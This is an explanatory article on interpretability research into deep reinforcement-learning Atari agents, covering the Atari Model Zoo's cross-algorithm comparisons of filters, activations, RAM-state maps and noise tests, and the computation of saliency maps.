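# Interpreting deep reinforcement-learning agents across many games and algorithms

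## Game-playing agents and what a score leaves unexplained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error: it acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. In deep reinforcement learning, the program is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that training tunes. Video games became a standard test for such systems in 2015, when Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the company DeepMind published DQN in *Nature*. This algorithm learned to play many Atari 2600 console games from the screen image. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) uses the game Breakout to explain that the learner starts with the pixels, the control paddle and the score, but without a person's everyday experience of balls and walls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents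 are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) recounts that later algorithms reached superhuman scores on all the Atari games in the benchmark. A score measures how well an agent plays but does not reveal what the network has learned, which a line of interpretability research tries to find out.

### Pong as a learning problem

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth across the screen. A side scores when the ball gets past the other side's paddle, and the first to 21 points wins. The game's own program moves the left paddle, and the agent, a trained neural network, moves the right one. At each step the agent receives an observation (recent screen images) and chooses an action, which in Pong amounts to moving up, moving down or staying still. The game then returns a reward of +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy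 is its rule for choosing actions based on observations. Blüml and colleagues followed common practice in holding each action for four frames and training for 200 million frames. This equals 15 choices a second and about 39 days of play at the console's normal speed.

Almost no action in Pong brings an immediate reward. A good shot is rewarded only when the opponent misses, many steps later. Reinforcement learning therefore uses the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less: R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a point won 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return. A value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given state, V(s), or from taking a given action in that state, Q(s, a). V(s) is low when the ball is heading for a corner that the agent's paddle cannot reach in time, even if the agent has played well until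 then.

### The standard input and network

The *Nature* paper also established an input format and a network that many later papers reuse. An Atari screen is a colour image 210 pixels high and 160 wide. Preprocessing converts it to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks it with the three frames before it, so the network receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. The frames are stacked to provide information about motion, because a single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is travelling.

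Three convolutional layers process this input. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the grid by the weights, adds up the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is an activation, the response of one unit (or neuron) to one patch. A filter with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other responds strongly to an edge and hardly at all to a blank background. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels that cover all four frames, so each has 256 weights. The second layer applies 64 filters of 4 by 4 to the first layer's activations, and the third applies 64 filters of 3 by 3 to the second's. Because the filters move in steps of four, two and one, a third-layer activation depends on a patch of 36 by 36 input pixels, large enough to include a paddle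 and a ball near it.

The third layer feeds a fully connected layer of 512 units, each of which takes every third-layer activation as input, and this layer feeds the output layer. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. An observation's hidden representation in one of these layers is the pattern of activations it produces there. In the fully connected layer, that pattern is a list of 512 numbers. The version of the network that Such, Madhavan and colleagues trained in *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017) has over four million weights. Anyone with the file can print all the weights, but none is labeled with what it does.

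### Three ways to train the same network

Value-based methods learn to predict returns and derive the policy from the predictions. DQN's output layer has one unit per action, which estimates Q(s, a), and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves during training. After each step, the algorithm compares its estimate with one that uses slightly more information, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. The error is the squared difference between the two. Backpropagation calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce it. In Pong, losing a point first lowers the estimates for the moment just before the miss, and over many updates this reduction spreads to earlier moments. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous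 Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this can make learning slow, since a reward directly changes only the value of the action that led to it.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The output layer gives a probability for each action, the agent samples an action from these probabilities, and the algorithm then raises the probability of actions that preceded good returns. Each update follows the gradient of log π(a|s), which is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more likely, multiplied by R − b, where R is the return and b is a baseline. If b is a learned estimate of V(s), then R − b measures how much better the action turned out than expected. Such a method is called an actor-critic, where the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates value. In A3C, which Mnih and colleagues introduced, the actor and critic share every layer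 except the output. A2C is closely related to A3C, PPO limits how far one update can move the policy, and IMPALA collects experience on many machines.

Evolutionary methods don't use backpropagation. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) applied evolution strategies (ES) to Atari. ES starts with one set of weights θ and makes n copies, adding different random noise ε to each at scale σ. Each copy plays an episode, and the algorithm keeps only the total score F. It then shifts the weights towards the noise that scored well: θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ, where α sets the step size. Deep GA, the genetic algorithm in *Deep Neuroevolution*, is cruder. It keeps a population of 1,000 networks, takes the top scorers as parents, and fills the next generation with noisy copies of randomly chosen parents, plus an unchanged copy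 of the best network. Neither algorithm learns a value function or receives information about which moves in an episode were good.

Overall scores hardly separate the three families. Salimans and colleagues report that ES did better than A3C on 23 Atari games and worse on 28. When Such and colleagues compared algorithms on 13 games, DQN, ES and the genetic algorithm each had the best score on three games and A3C on four, though the algorithms had trained on different numbers of frames.

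There is still reason to expect the same network to represent different things when trained with different algorithms. Suppose the ball approaches the agent along the same path in two Pong positions, but the opponent is well placed in one and out of position in the other. The best move may be the same in both. A value-based network still has to output different numbers, because the expected returns differ, while a network that outputs only action probabilities can treat the two positions as the same. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) found a contrast of this kind in a maze. Its DQN and PPO agents had identical hidden layers and both solved the task, but DQN represented places similarly when they had an equivalent role in the maze's structure, whereas PPO did so when they called for the same move.

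The distinction is less sharp in actor-critic agents, since the critic needs value information too. When Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) gave the actor and critic separate networks in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, the actor's network came to hold mainly information relevant to choosing actions, and the critic's mainly information relevant to value and to how the game unfolds. The training signal constrains the hidden layers least in evolutionary methods, because selection depends only on a network's total score, not on what the network computes to reach it.

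### The Arcade Learning Environment and the RAM state

Comparing algorithms requires many games that share one interface. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced such an interface, built on Stella, an open-source emulator of the Atari 2600. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) passes screen images to the agent, accepts the 18 possible joystick actions, and uses the change in the game's score as the reward. Researchers commonly use it with more than 50 games. It can also save a game's exact state and restore it later, so two agents, or the same agent on two runs, can start from the same moment.

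The console has only 128 bytes (1,024 bits) of RAM, which hold the true state of the game, such as the positions of objects and the score. Researchers can read the ball's height from RAM, for example, and use it as the correct answer when testing what a network encodes. They can also change a game by overwriting RAM, which is how Blüml and colleagues made their altered versions, because the games' source code is proprietary. Although RAM holds the complete game state, simple agents that Bellemare and colleagues trained on its bits did no better than agents that worked from the screen.

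### Drawing representations in two dimensions

A representation of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, which can't be drawn directly. Researchers usually plot such points on a plane with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which tries to keep neighbours together. For each point, t-SNE gives every other point a weight of exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them, and divides each weight by the sum of the weights, so that close points get large shares. A setting called the perplexity controls how wide a neighbourhood counts. The algorithm then places the points on the plane, computes comparable shares from 1/(1 + d²) using the distances there, and moves the points step by step to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of shares. In a plot of an agent's play, each dot is one frame. Researchers colour the dots by score or predicted value and look up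 the frames behind each cluster.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that the same well-clustered plot can come from data with strongly separated groups or from data with almost no separation. Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged, because the constant cancels when the algorithm divides by the sum, but a large constant makes the differences between distances relatively tiny. The order of neighbours stays the same, so a t-SNE plot is better evidence of which frames lie near each other than of how distinct the groups are. The paper also proves that t-SNE cannot depict one point as extremely far from all the rest.

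Another drawback of plotting hidden representations is that each plot covers only one network, because each training run learns its own encoding. In *An Atari Model Zoo*, a collection of agents trained with seven algorithms, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) plotted the RAM states that the agents visited, so that several agents could appear in one plot.

### Equal scores from different cues

Two Pong agents could both win 21 to 0, one by moving its paddle to the height of the ball and the other by moving its paddle to the height of the opponent's paddle. The score doesn't show which strategy an agent uses, because Pong's built-in opponent follows the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) measured a correlation of more than 99% between the heights of the ball and the opponent in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

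An agent with a readable decision tree compared the heights of the two paddles in Pong and largely ignored the ball. After noticing this, researchers hid the opponent from view while it went on playing. Deep PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong fell to the level of random play, and DQN agents dropped similarly. Decision-tree agents trained without access to the opponent's position could play both versions, so the game can be played without that information. The evidence that the deep agents relied on the opponent is less direct than for the tree, because they had never seen a screen with one paddle in training, and the unfamiliar image alone could have disrupted their play.

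Other work also suggests this, though not conclusively. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time. It concludes from saliency maps, which are heat maps of how much each part of the input affects the output, that the agent had overfitted to that opponent. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), agents in a custom version of Pong learned better policies against an opponent that always tracked the ball than against one that tracked it only on approach. The agents may have used the opponent's paddle as a second indicator of the ball's position, but an opponent that always tracks the ball may also just be easier to beat.

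### What the network holds, what the agent uses, what it would do

Saying that an agent "knows where the ball is" combines three questions. One is what information the network contains. A researcher can answer it by recording the network's hidden representations and training a probe, a small classifier or regression, to predict the ball's height from them. The probe might well succeed even if the agent steers by the opponent's paddle, because the agent's filters process the whole screen, including the ball.

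What an agent uses to choose its actions is a causal question, so answering it requires an intervention. Researchers deliberately change the game state, the input or the activations, then check whether the action changes. For example, if they shift the ball but leave the opponent's paddle where it is, an agent that relies on the ball will tend to move differently, while one that relies only on the paddle will not.

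How the agent would play a changed game is a separate question. An agent that does use the ball may fail when the ball changes colour, if its filters depend on brightness. An agent that relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what the task is about, can keep winning as long as the cue holds. Blüml and colleagues tested value-based and policy-gradient agents on altered versions of 17 games, most of them simplifications, and found large drops in score overall. Such a drop shows that the policy does not carry over to the new version, but a researcher has to change one thing at a time to learn which dependence broke.

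### How far one finding reaches

Answers to these questions come from particular agents and may not hold for others. They depend on the game. For example, the Pong shortcut cannot arise in Breakout, which has no opponent. They may also depend on the algorithm, for the reasons the maze experiment illustrates, and on the architecture. In the tests by Blüml and colleagues, architecture affected how well agents coped with altered games more than the choice of algorithm did. Even two runs of one algorithm on one game start from different random weights, so there is no reason to expect unit 40 in one network to match unit 40 in the other.

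To check whether scores generalised across games, Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and tested them on 50 others drawn at random from a list of 123. One method, which detected objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the tuning games and far worse on the unseen ones. Interpretability research began with narrower tests. *An Atari Model Zoo* notes that researchers had tried many of the techniques on one algorithm and a handful of hand-selected games. Training a single algorithm three times on each of 55 games produces 165 agents, so a study that dissects one agent in each of three games examines only three of them. If the researcher chose those games because their objects are easy to recognise, the three agents are also not a random sample.

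## Comparing seven algorithms on the same games: the Atari Zoo

*An Atari Model Zoo* (Such et al., IJCAI 2019) introduced the Atari Zoo, a public collection of trained agents with software for inspecting them. The collection was meant to make it practical to study many agents at once, which was difficult because training agents on dozens of games takes expensive hardware, each algorithm's code stores its agents in a different format, and researchers keep rewriting the same analysis tools. The paper also reports a first set of analyses comparing value-based, policy-gradient and evolutionary agents. One analysis covers all 55 games in the collection, but those that look most closely at what a network has learned cover one to three games.

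### The agents in the collection

Such and colleagues trained five of the algorithms themselves. A2C and IMPALA are policy-gradient methods, ES and Deep GA are evolutionary, and Ape-X is a value-based variant of DQN in which many copies of the agent (here 384) play at once while one learner trains on their pooled experience. For the other two, DQN and an improved version called Rainbow, they used trained agents from Dopamine, a software package from Google Brain. Each algorithm has at least three runs on each game, for a total of at least 1,155 fully trained agents.

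All the agents receive the standard stack of four frames and have the same three convolutional layers, so a researcher can compare filters across all seven algorithms. Their later layers differ. A2C and IMPALA have an extra output that estimates V(s). Ape-X splits the fully connected part into two streams, one for the value of the state and one for the advantage of each action. Rainbow has 51 outputs per action instead of one, and each gives the probability that the return will fall in a particular band, so an output unit in Rainbow means something different from one in DQN.

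The agents were also trained differently. A2C trained for 400 million frames, and Dopamine's agents trained for 200 rounds of 250,000 steps, or 200 million frames at four frames a step. In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such and colleagues had trained the genetic algorithm for one billion frames. In *Dopamine*, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) also used "sticky actions", where the emulator repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Their version of Rainbow includes only three of the original's six improvements.

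Such settings can change which algorithm looks best. Castro and colleagues ran four value-based algorithms on the game Seaquest. C51 was far ahead when each algorithm used its originally published settings, but IQN led from early in training when all four used Dopamine's uniform settings. A difference between the Zoo's DQN and A2C agents could therefore come from their training set-ups as well as from the algorithms.

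### Choosing which version of an agent to compare

An agent changes throughout training, so the Zoo keeps copies of each one when untrained, after one, two, four, six and ten hours, after 400 million and one billion frames, and at the end of training. It also keeps a copy from when the agent reached human-level performance, if it did. For DQN and Rainbow, it has only the final agents, because Dopamine had released no others in a usable form. Such and colleagues then let every copy play for 2,500 steps and stored the screens, the network's inputs, the RAM states and the hidden representations.

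Which copy of each agent to use depends on the question. Comparing agents after the same number of frames shows how efficiently each algorithm learns from experience, and comparing them after the same number of hours shows how quickly each learns in real time. Testing whether two algorithms learn different features can require comparing agents with equal scores. Rainbow usually scores higher than DQN, so a final Rainbow agent tends to survive longer and reach screens that the DQN agent never sees. Its features may differ because it plays better, and those of a lower-scoring Rainbow agent might be much like DQN's.

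Matching scores also has a drawback, since it may pair an agent from early in one algorithm's training with a finished agent from another's. Such and colleagues did not match scores in their published comparisons but planned to in a follow-up to their noise tests.

To save computation, the Atari Zoo paper runs many of its analyses on 13 of the 55 games. It calls this subset representative, but the subset came from *Deep Neuroevolution*, which chose five games on which ES did well (Frostbite, Gravitar, Kangaroo, Venture and Zaxxon), four on which it did badly (Amidar, Enduro, Skiing and Seaquest), and the first four suitable games in alphabetical order (Assault, Asterix, Asteroids and Atlantis). Nine of the 13 games were therefore chosen based on the performance of ES, one of the algorithms being compared. The subset also excludes Pong and Breakout, the usual examples in this field.

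### First-layer filters and past frames

Most of a network's weights are hard to interpret, but those in the first layer connect directly to pixels, so a researcher can display each filter as images. The input has four frames, so each filter gives four images of 8 by 8 weights.

Filters in agents trained with backpropagation often had visible spatial structure. Some resembled edge detectors, although they were never as crisp as those in networks trained on photographs, perhaps because Atari graphics are so simple. Filters from ES and the genetic algorithm looked irregular, even in games where these algorithms scored competitively. DQN and A2C often fail to learn Venture, and when they failed, their filters consistently looked random too. The structure therefore seems to come from successful learning with backpropagation and not just from the design of the network.

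Such and colleagues then compared the filters' weights across the four frames by dividing the average absolute weight for each frame by the average for the newest one. In the DQN, Rainbow, Ape-X and A2C agents, the older the frame, the smaller the weights. In the ES and genetic-algorithm agents, the weights were about equally large for all four frames, as in filters made of random numbers. The plot averages three runs per game over a sample of games and leaves out IMPALA. A penalty on large weights can't explain the difference, because ES used one too.

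The paper suggests that reward gradients depend more strongly on what is happening now. ES fits this explanation poorly. *Deep Neuroevolution* had counted ES as a gradient-based method because it estimates the gradient of the reward from the scores of its noisy copies. If that gradient favoured the newest frame, ES should show some of the same preference, unless its estimate is too rough. Evolution may hardly shape individual first-layer weights at all. Both evolutionary algorithms add equally strong noise to every weight, whichever frame it applies to, and evaluate millions of weights by a single total score. Their filters could then stay close to their random starting values or drift away from them at random. A researcher could check how far the weights moved by comparing them with the untrained copies in the Zoo.

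Small weights on old frames also don't prove that an agent ignores them, because later layers can amplify a weak signal. Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, had measured the use of past frames in another way, from behaviour alone. They trained DQN on 49 Atari games and recorded 10,000 games by each agent. Their method relies on mutual information, I(A; X), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about A. They computed

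M₀ = I(Aₜ; Xₜ), M₁ = I(Aₜ; Zₜ₋₁ | Xₜ), M₂ = I(Aₜ; Zₜ₋₂ | Xₜ, Zₜ₋₁),

and so on, where Aₜ is the action at time t, Xₜ is the current screen, and Zₜ₋₁ is the previous screen together with its action and reward. M₁ is what the previous step adds to a prediction of the action when the current screen is already known. If M₁ and all later terms are zero, the agent's choices depend only on the current screen.

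Estimates from limited data are rarely exactly zero, so Dann and colleagues also recomputed each one 100 times with randomly drawn actions in place of the real ones. They counted a result as significant only if it reached the 95th percentile of these random versions. They also proved that the sum M₁ + M₂ + … is a lower bound on the logarithm of the number of memory states any agent needs to play this way, whatever its network looks like.

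The use of memory differed sharply between games. Dann and colleagues had identified eight games in which DQN used memory. To compare with these results, Such and colleagues ranked all 55 games by the ratio of past to present weights in their DQN agents' filters. Three of the eight games were in the top four of the ranking, and six were in the top twelve of the games that both studies covered, where about two would be expected by chance. The agreement is more convincing because the two studies trained their agents separately. However, a correlation over all the shared games would be stronger evidence, since Such and colleagues give no reason for stopping at four and twelve.

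The behavioural measure is also limited because it depends on the same screen appearing many times in the recordings. If a screen appears only once, it is enough to identify the recorded action, and earlier frames add no information. The measure will therefore tend to show little memory use in games with busy, changing screens, whether or not the agent relies on memory.

### Finding a filter that follows the submarine

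In Seaquest, the submarine has to shoot enemies, avoid collisions and surface periodically for oxygen. The Zoo's software can make videos that show an agent's play next to the activations of all its units. In one such video of an Ape-X agent, the researchers noticed a bright spot in the third convolutional layer that followed the submarine around the screen.

They checked this impression with a second tool, which finds the image patches that activate a chosen filter most strongly. For each observation as the agent plays, the tool stores an activation map, which holds the filter's response at every position. It records the value and location of the highest activation in each map, then ranks the observations by that value. For the top-ranked observations, it uses the sizes and steps of the filters to trace the activation back to the patch of input pixels that produced it. Uber's *Creating a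 Zoo of Atari-Playing Agents* (2019), an article by members of the same team, shows the top six observations and reports that the filter was indeed tracking the submarine.

A third-layer patch covers about 18% of the input, so it will sometimes contain the submarine by chance. Six patches that all contain it are better evidence, but the procedure allows the top observations to come from the same few seconds of play. The list also leaves out the filter's weaker responses, which might be to other objects.

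The patch finder revealed two more filters, both in the first layer of a Rainbow agent for Seaquest. One always responded most strongly at the same place on the screen, and later layers might use it as a reference point for locating objects. The other responded to blinking. The oxygen meter blinks when oxygen runs low, and the submarine can blink before the oxygen runs out.

Such and colleagues found no filter like the submarine detector in ES or genetic-algorithm agents, whose activations seemed more spread out. They searched by eye, so they may have missed some. The RAM state contains the submarine's true position. A researcher could use it to measure how closely each filter's strongest activation follows the submarine in every agent, and so compare all seven algorithms instead of describing one agent's filter.

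### Activation maximisation

The patch finder can only choose among screens the agent has seen. Activation maximisation instead builds an input from scratch. The procedure starts with four frames of random noise and keeps the network's weights fixed. Backpropagation computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the chosen unit's activation, a(x), and the algorithm shifts all the pixels accordingly:

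x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x,

where x is the input and η is the step size. After many repetitions, the input excites the unit strongly.

Without further constraints, the result often looks like static. Such and colleagues used the Lucid software library and shifted the image by a few random pixels at each step, so that a pattern had to work in slightly different positions. For some images, they also subtracted two penalties from a(x): one for differences between neighbouring pixels, to make the image smoother, and one for the overall size of the pixel values, to remove anything that doesn't help activate the unit.

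The researchers applied the method mostly to DQN and Rainbow agents, with mixed results. In Seaquest, the synthetic inputs for first-layer units looked like patterns that edge detectors respond to. Those for third-layer units contained object-like shapes and, in some cases, features that blinked from one frame to the next. The patch finder helped interpret these images. One Rainbow unit whose synthetic input contained blinking objects responded most in real play when the submarine was blinking and about to explode. Another unit's image was unclear, and only the patches showed that it responded when the submarine approached the surface. In Pong, the synthetic inputs for third-layer units contained vertical lines and small ball-like shapes. In Freeway, where the player crosses a road, the researchers examined three units in the fully connected layer of each network and found one in Rainbow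 that appeared to capture the lanes.

At the output layer in Seaquest, the Rainbow image seemed to show the submarine's location and the seabed, whereas the DQN images were not interpretable. This may be because the outputs represent different quantities, rather than because Rainbow has learned clearer features. The Rainbow unit gives the probability of a particular low return, so maximising it favours images of a specific kind of situation. A DQN output estimates an average return, which many unrelated patterns might raise.

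Uber reports that, for the submarine filter in the Ape-X agent, the method filled the screen with blobs resembling submarines. When the researchers fed this image back into the network, the filter responded strongly across its whole map. The article treats the film, the patches and the synthetic image as independent evidence for the same conclusion, but the film and the patches both come from the agent's ordinary play, and the strong response to the synthetic image mainly confirms that the optimisation worked. The new evidence is the resemblance to submarines, which depends on a person's judgement. None of the three checks shows that the agent needs the filter. The researchers don't report testing this by setting the filter's activations to zero and seeing whether the agent still steered properly.

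Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, were more pessimistic about basic activation maximisation. They tried it on a DQN agent, using smoothing penalties, blurring, random shifts, rotations, scaling and cropping. Every version produced images that looked nothing like the game. They concluded that the features in these networks are not complex enough for the method to recover a realistic screen.

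Rupprecht and colleagues solved this by restricting the search to realistic images. They trained a second network, a generator, on 10,000 frames of the agent's play to compress each screen into 100 numbers and rebuild it. The search then adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels. An ordinary generator tends to lose small objects, since a missing ball in Pong changes only a few pixels. They therefore gave more weight to pixels that strongly influenced the agent's decision and penalised reconstructions that changed the agent's outputs. They tested the generator by having agents play from rebuilt screens. The Pong agent's average score was 14 on the real screens, −8 with an ordinary generator and 14 with theirs. In Q\*bert, the score still fell from 64 to 31 with their generator.

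The method worked with the same settings on about 50 games. Its images are easier to read, but much of their realism comes from the generator. Rupprecht and colleagues obtained reasonable images even for Montezuma's Revenge, which their agent had not meaningfully learned to play. A plausible screen therefore does not show that the agent understands the objects on it.

### One map for several agents

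To show several agents on one t-SNE plot, Such and colleagues pooled the recorded RAM states from all the available runs of a game. They reduced the 1,024 bits of each state to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then ran t-SNE for 3,000 steps with a perplexity of 30. Clicking on a dot in the plot shows the game screen for that state.

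In the published map of A2C, ES and Ape-X agents playing Seaquest, A2C and ES cover similar regions, while Ape-X occupies a different part. Videos show that this is because all three runs of A2C, ES and the genetic algorithm took the submarine to the bottom of the sea and shot from there until the oxygen ran out, while DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X learned more sophisticated strategies.

Different algorithms settled on the same poor strategy here. Similar play doesn't imply similar networks, though, since A2C and ES weighted past frames very differently. The paper's explanation is that algorithms that search directly for a better policy can get stuck because surfacing earns no points at first, while those that learn the value of each action can avoid this. But DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X also all store past experience and train on it repeatedly, so we can't tell from this comparison which feature helped.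 The comparison also covers only one game.

The map is a rough measure of how similar two game states are. RAM stores numbers in binary, so going from 7 to 8 flips four bits (0111 to 1000), but going from 8 to 9 flips only one. Timers and the score count as much as the submarine's position. Ape-X scores higher, so part of the separation may reflect later stages of the game that the other agents never reached. The videos show the difference in strategy much more clearly than the map does.

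### Adding noise to screens and weights

To test whether agents still perform well when their input changes slightly, Such and colleagues added increasingly strong random noise to the observations in the 13-game subset and tracked the scores, averaged over three runs. One plot shows each agent's score as a share of what the same algorithm achieved without noise, and the other shows it as a share of the best score any algorithm achieved on the game. Both plots set random play to zero. The first plot leaves out three games in which at least one algorithm did worse than random play even without noise.

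Algorithms that search directly for a policy lost a smaller share of their starting scores than value-based ones did. The paper cautions that this comparison is confounded by the value-based agents' higher scores. For example, if noise lowers one agent's score from 10,000 to 5,000 and another's from 2,000 to 1,600, the second keeps 80% of its score and the first only 50%, but the first still scores about three times as much. The agent's strategy also matters. An agent that sits on the seabed and shoots may lose less from a noisy screen because it needs less precise information than one that has to watch its oxygen and find its way to the surface.

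The researchers also added noise to the weights of the convolutional layers, the only part all the networks share. A2C and IMPALA held up somewhat better than the rest, although the researchers report no clear overall trend. They had expected the evolutionary agents to cope best, because these agents train through random changes to their weights. Differences in score also affect this test. The size of the weights might too, because the same amount of noise disturbs small weights more than large ones, and the researchers mention no correction for this when describing the test.

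### Naming the algorithm from a single frame

If each algorithm has its own style of play, the screens it reaches should reveal which algorithm was playing. Such and colleagues tested this by training a separate image classifier for each of the 13 games to identify the algorithm that had produced a frame. Each classifier was a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They collected 2,501 frames from each agent's play, kept only the newest image from each stack of four, and set aside 20% of the frames for testing.

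They report the results as F1 scores. For a given algorithm, precision is the share of frames the classifier assigned to it that really were its own, and recall is the share of its own frames that the classifier found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing among seven equally common algorithms would score about 0.14. The mean score across algorithms was 0.96 in five games (Amidar, Asterix, Asteroids, Venture and Zaxxon), between 0.86 and 0.94 in seven others, and 0.73 in Atlantis. The score for each algorithm was at least 0.5 in every game. In Seaquest, where the mean was 0.88, the classifier most often confused A2C, ES and the genetic algorithm with one another, as expected from their shared strategy. Errors pooled across all 13 games showed a similar pattern.

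These high scores may overstate how distinctive the algorithms are. The paper doesn't say that the test frames came from runs the classifier had not seen in training. If the researchers split the frames at random, 96% of the test frames would have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. The classifier could then succeed by recognising behaviour specific to individual runs. It would be better to train the classifier on two runs of each algorithm and test it on the third. The screen also displays the score and often the remaining lives, so the classifier may partly be separating strong players from weak ones.

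Even with those problems fixed, the test would measure which states an agent visits, not how its network represents them. Two networks could make the same moves while encoding the game differently, or encode it similarly but reach different parts of the game after a few different choices. To compare representations, researchers have to show the agents the same states and examine their hidden layers, as Halvagal and colleagues later did with DQN and PPO.

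### How many games each analysis covered

| Analysis | Games | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of past to present filter weights | 55 | DQN only |
| Filter weights for each of the four frames | A sample, apparently the 13-game subset | Six algorithms, three runs each |
| Noise in observations and in weights | 13, or 10 relative to each algorithm's own score | Three runs per algorithm |
| Frame classifier | 13, with one classifier per game | Several runs per algorithm |
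| Published pictures of filters | Seaquest and Venture | Examples from six algorithms |
| Patch finder | Seaquest | One Ape-X and one Rainbow agent |
| Activation maximisation | Seaquest, Pong and Freeway | Mostly one DQN and one Rainbow agent per game |
| Published map of RAM states | Seaquest | Runs of A2C, ES and Ape-X |

The analyses in the upper half of the table produce numbers automatically, so running them on more games takes only more computing time. Those in the lower half require a person to interpret pictures, and they covered only a few of the Zoo's 55 games. As a result, the evidence that backpropagation and evolution produce different first-layer filters is fairly broad, while the submarine detector is a finding about one filter in one agent. Every row of the lower half includes Seaquest, a game in which differences between the algorithms are unusually easy to see because some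 learn to surface and others don't.

### Later use and other collections of agents

Later researchers seem to have made little use of the Zoo's agents, although papers such as *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022) cite it. *Explain Your Move* (2019), a study of saliency maps, instead used A3C agents from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. Rupprecht and colleagues trained their own DQN agents and took another agent from a different public repository. *Zoo-Tuning* (2021) used three Atari games to study whether experience with one game helps an agent learn another, which Such and colleagues had proposed studying with the Zoo. However, its agents were based on a version of Rainbow that the Zoo doesn't include.

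Practical problems may explain some of this. The code for Uber's *Atari Zoo* needs a version of the TensorFlow library older than 2.0, which came out in 2019. The paper describes seven algorithms, but the code's documentation lists only six, four that the team trained and two from Dopamine. The team added IMPALA late, and their January 2019 article still mentions it as an algorithm to add. By 2022, it was unclear whether people could still download the agents.

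Dopamine is a larger source of value-based agents than the Zoo. Castro and colleagues released five runs each of DQN, C51, Rainbow and IQN on 60 games, 1,200 runs in total. Having five runs per game rather than the Zoo's three makes it easier to estimate how much agents vary by chance.

In 2022, a research group at the security company Bitdefender released over 25,000 saved agents from 500 training runs. The release covers DQN and its variant M-DQN on 60 games with three runs each, along with C51 and another version of DQN on 28 games. Every run has 51 checkpoints, most of them from late in training, so researchers can follow how an agent changes or match agents by score. The Zoo's copies of DQN and Rainbow don't allow either. The group had trained C51 and the other version of DQN on more games, but left out about half of those agents because the current version of the Arcade Learning Environment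 doesn't support the game files they were trained on.

More recent releases are smaller. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, the 2025 study of altered games, provided selected agents for some of the games and promised a wider release once the paper was accepted. The large collections from Dopamine and Bitdefender contain only value-based agents. Researchers who want to compare families of algorithms therefore still tend to train their own. Halvagal and colleagues did so in 2026, which limited their transfer experiments to three Atari games with three runs each.

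## Saliency maps: how they are computed and whether their explanations survive tests

Most of the Zoo's tools start from a unit inside the network and look for inputs that activate it. Saliency maps start from the network's output, either the choice of action or the estimate of value, and show which regions of the screen affect it most. The maps are easy to read, so viewers may infer too much from them. If a map highlights the ball in Breakout, for example, a viewer will naturally conclude that the agent is tracking the ball. Several groups have tested conclusions of this kind, with mixed results.

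### Four kinds of map

A gradient map, or Jacobian map, uses the same pixel derivatives as activation maximisation but leaves the screen unchanged. The researcher chooses an output f and displays ∂f/∂xᵢ for every pixel xᵢ. The method is fast because one backward pass gives the whole map. However, the derivative measures the effect of tiny changes in brightness, which rarely match anything that can happen in the game. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus and colleagues found gradient maps of Atari agents hard to interpret and proposed an alternative that many later studies have used or criticised.

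Their method produces a perturbation map. It blurs one small patch of the screen and measures how much the network's outputs change. To blur the patch around pixel (i, j), it mixes the original image I with a blurred copy A:

I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M.

The mask M is close to 1 at (i, j) and fades to 0 a short distance away, so the rest of the screen stays sharp. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, leaves a faint smear and makes the ball's position uncertain. The patch's score is half the squared change in the outputs:

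S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

where π is the list of outputs, one per action, before the network converts them into probabilities. Suppose an agent has two actions and blurring a patch moves the outputs from (2.0, 0.5) to (1.2, 0.9). The changes are −0.8 and 0.4, their squares are 0.64 and 0.16, and S = ½ × 0.80 = 0.40. The method repeats this for every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the screen. A second map does the same for the critic, using ½(V(I) − V(I′))².

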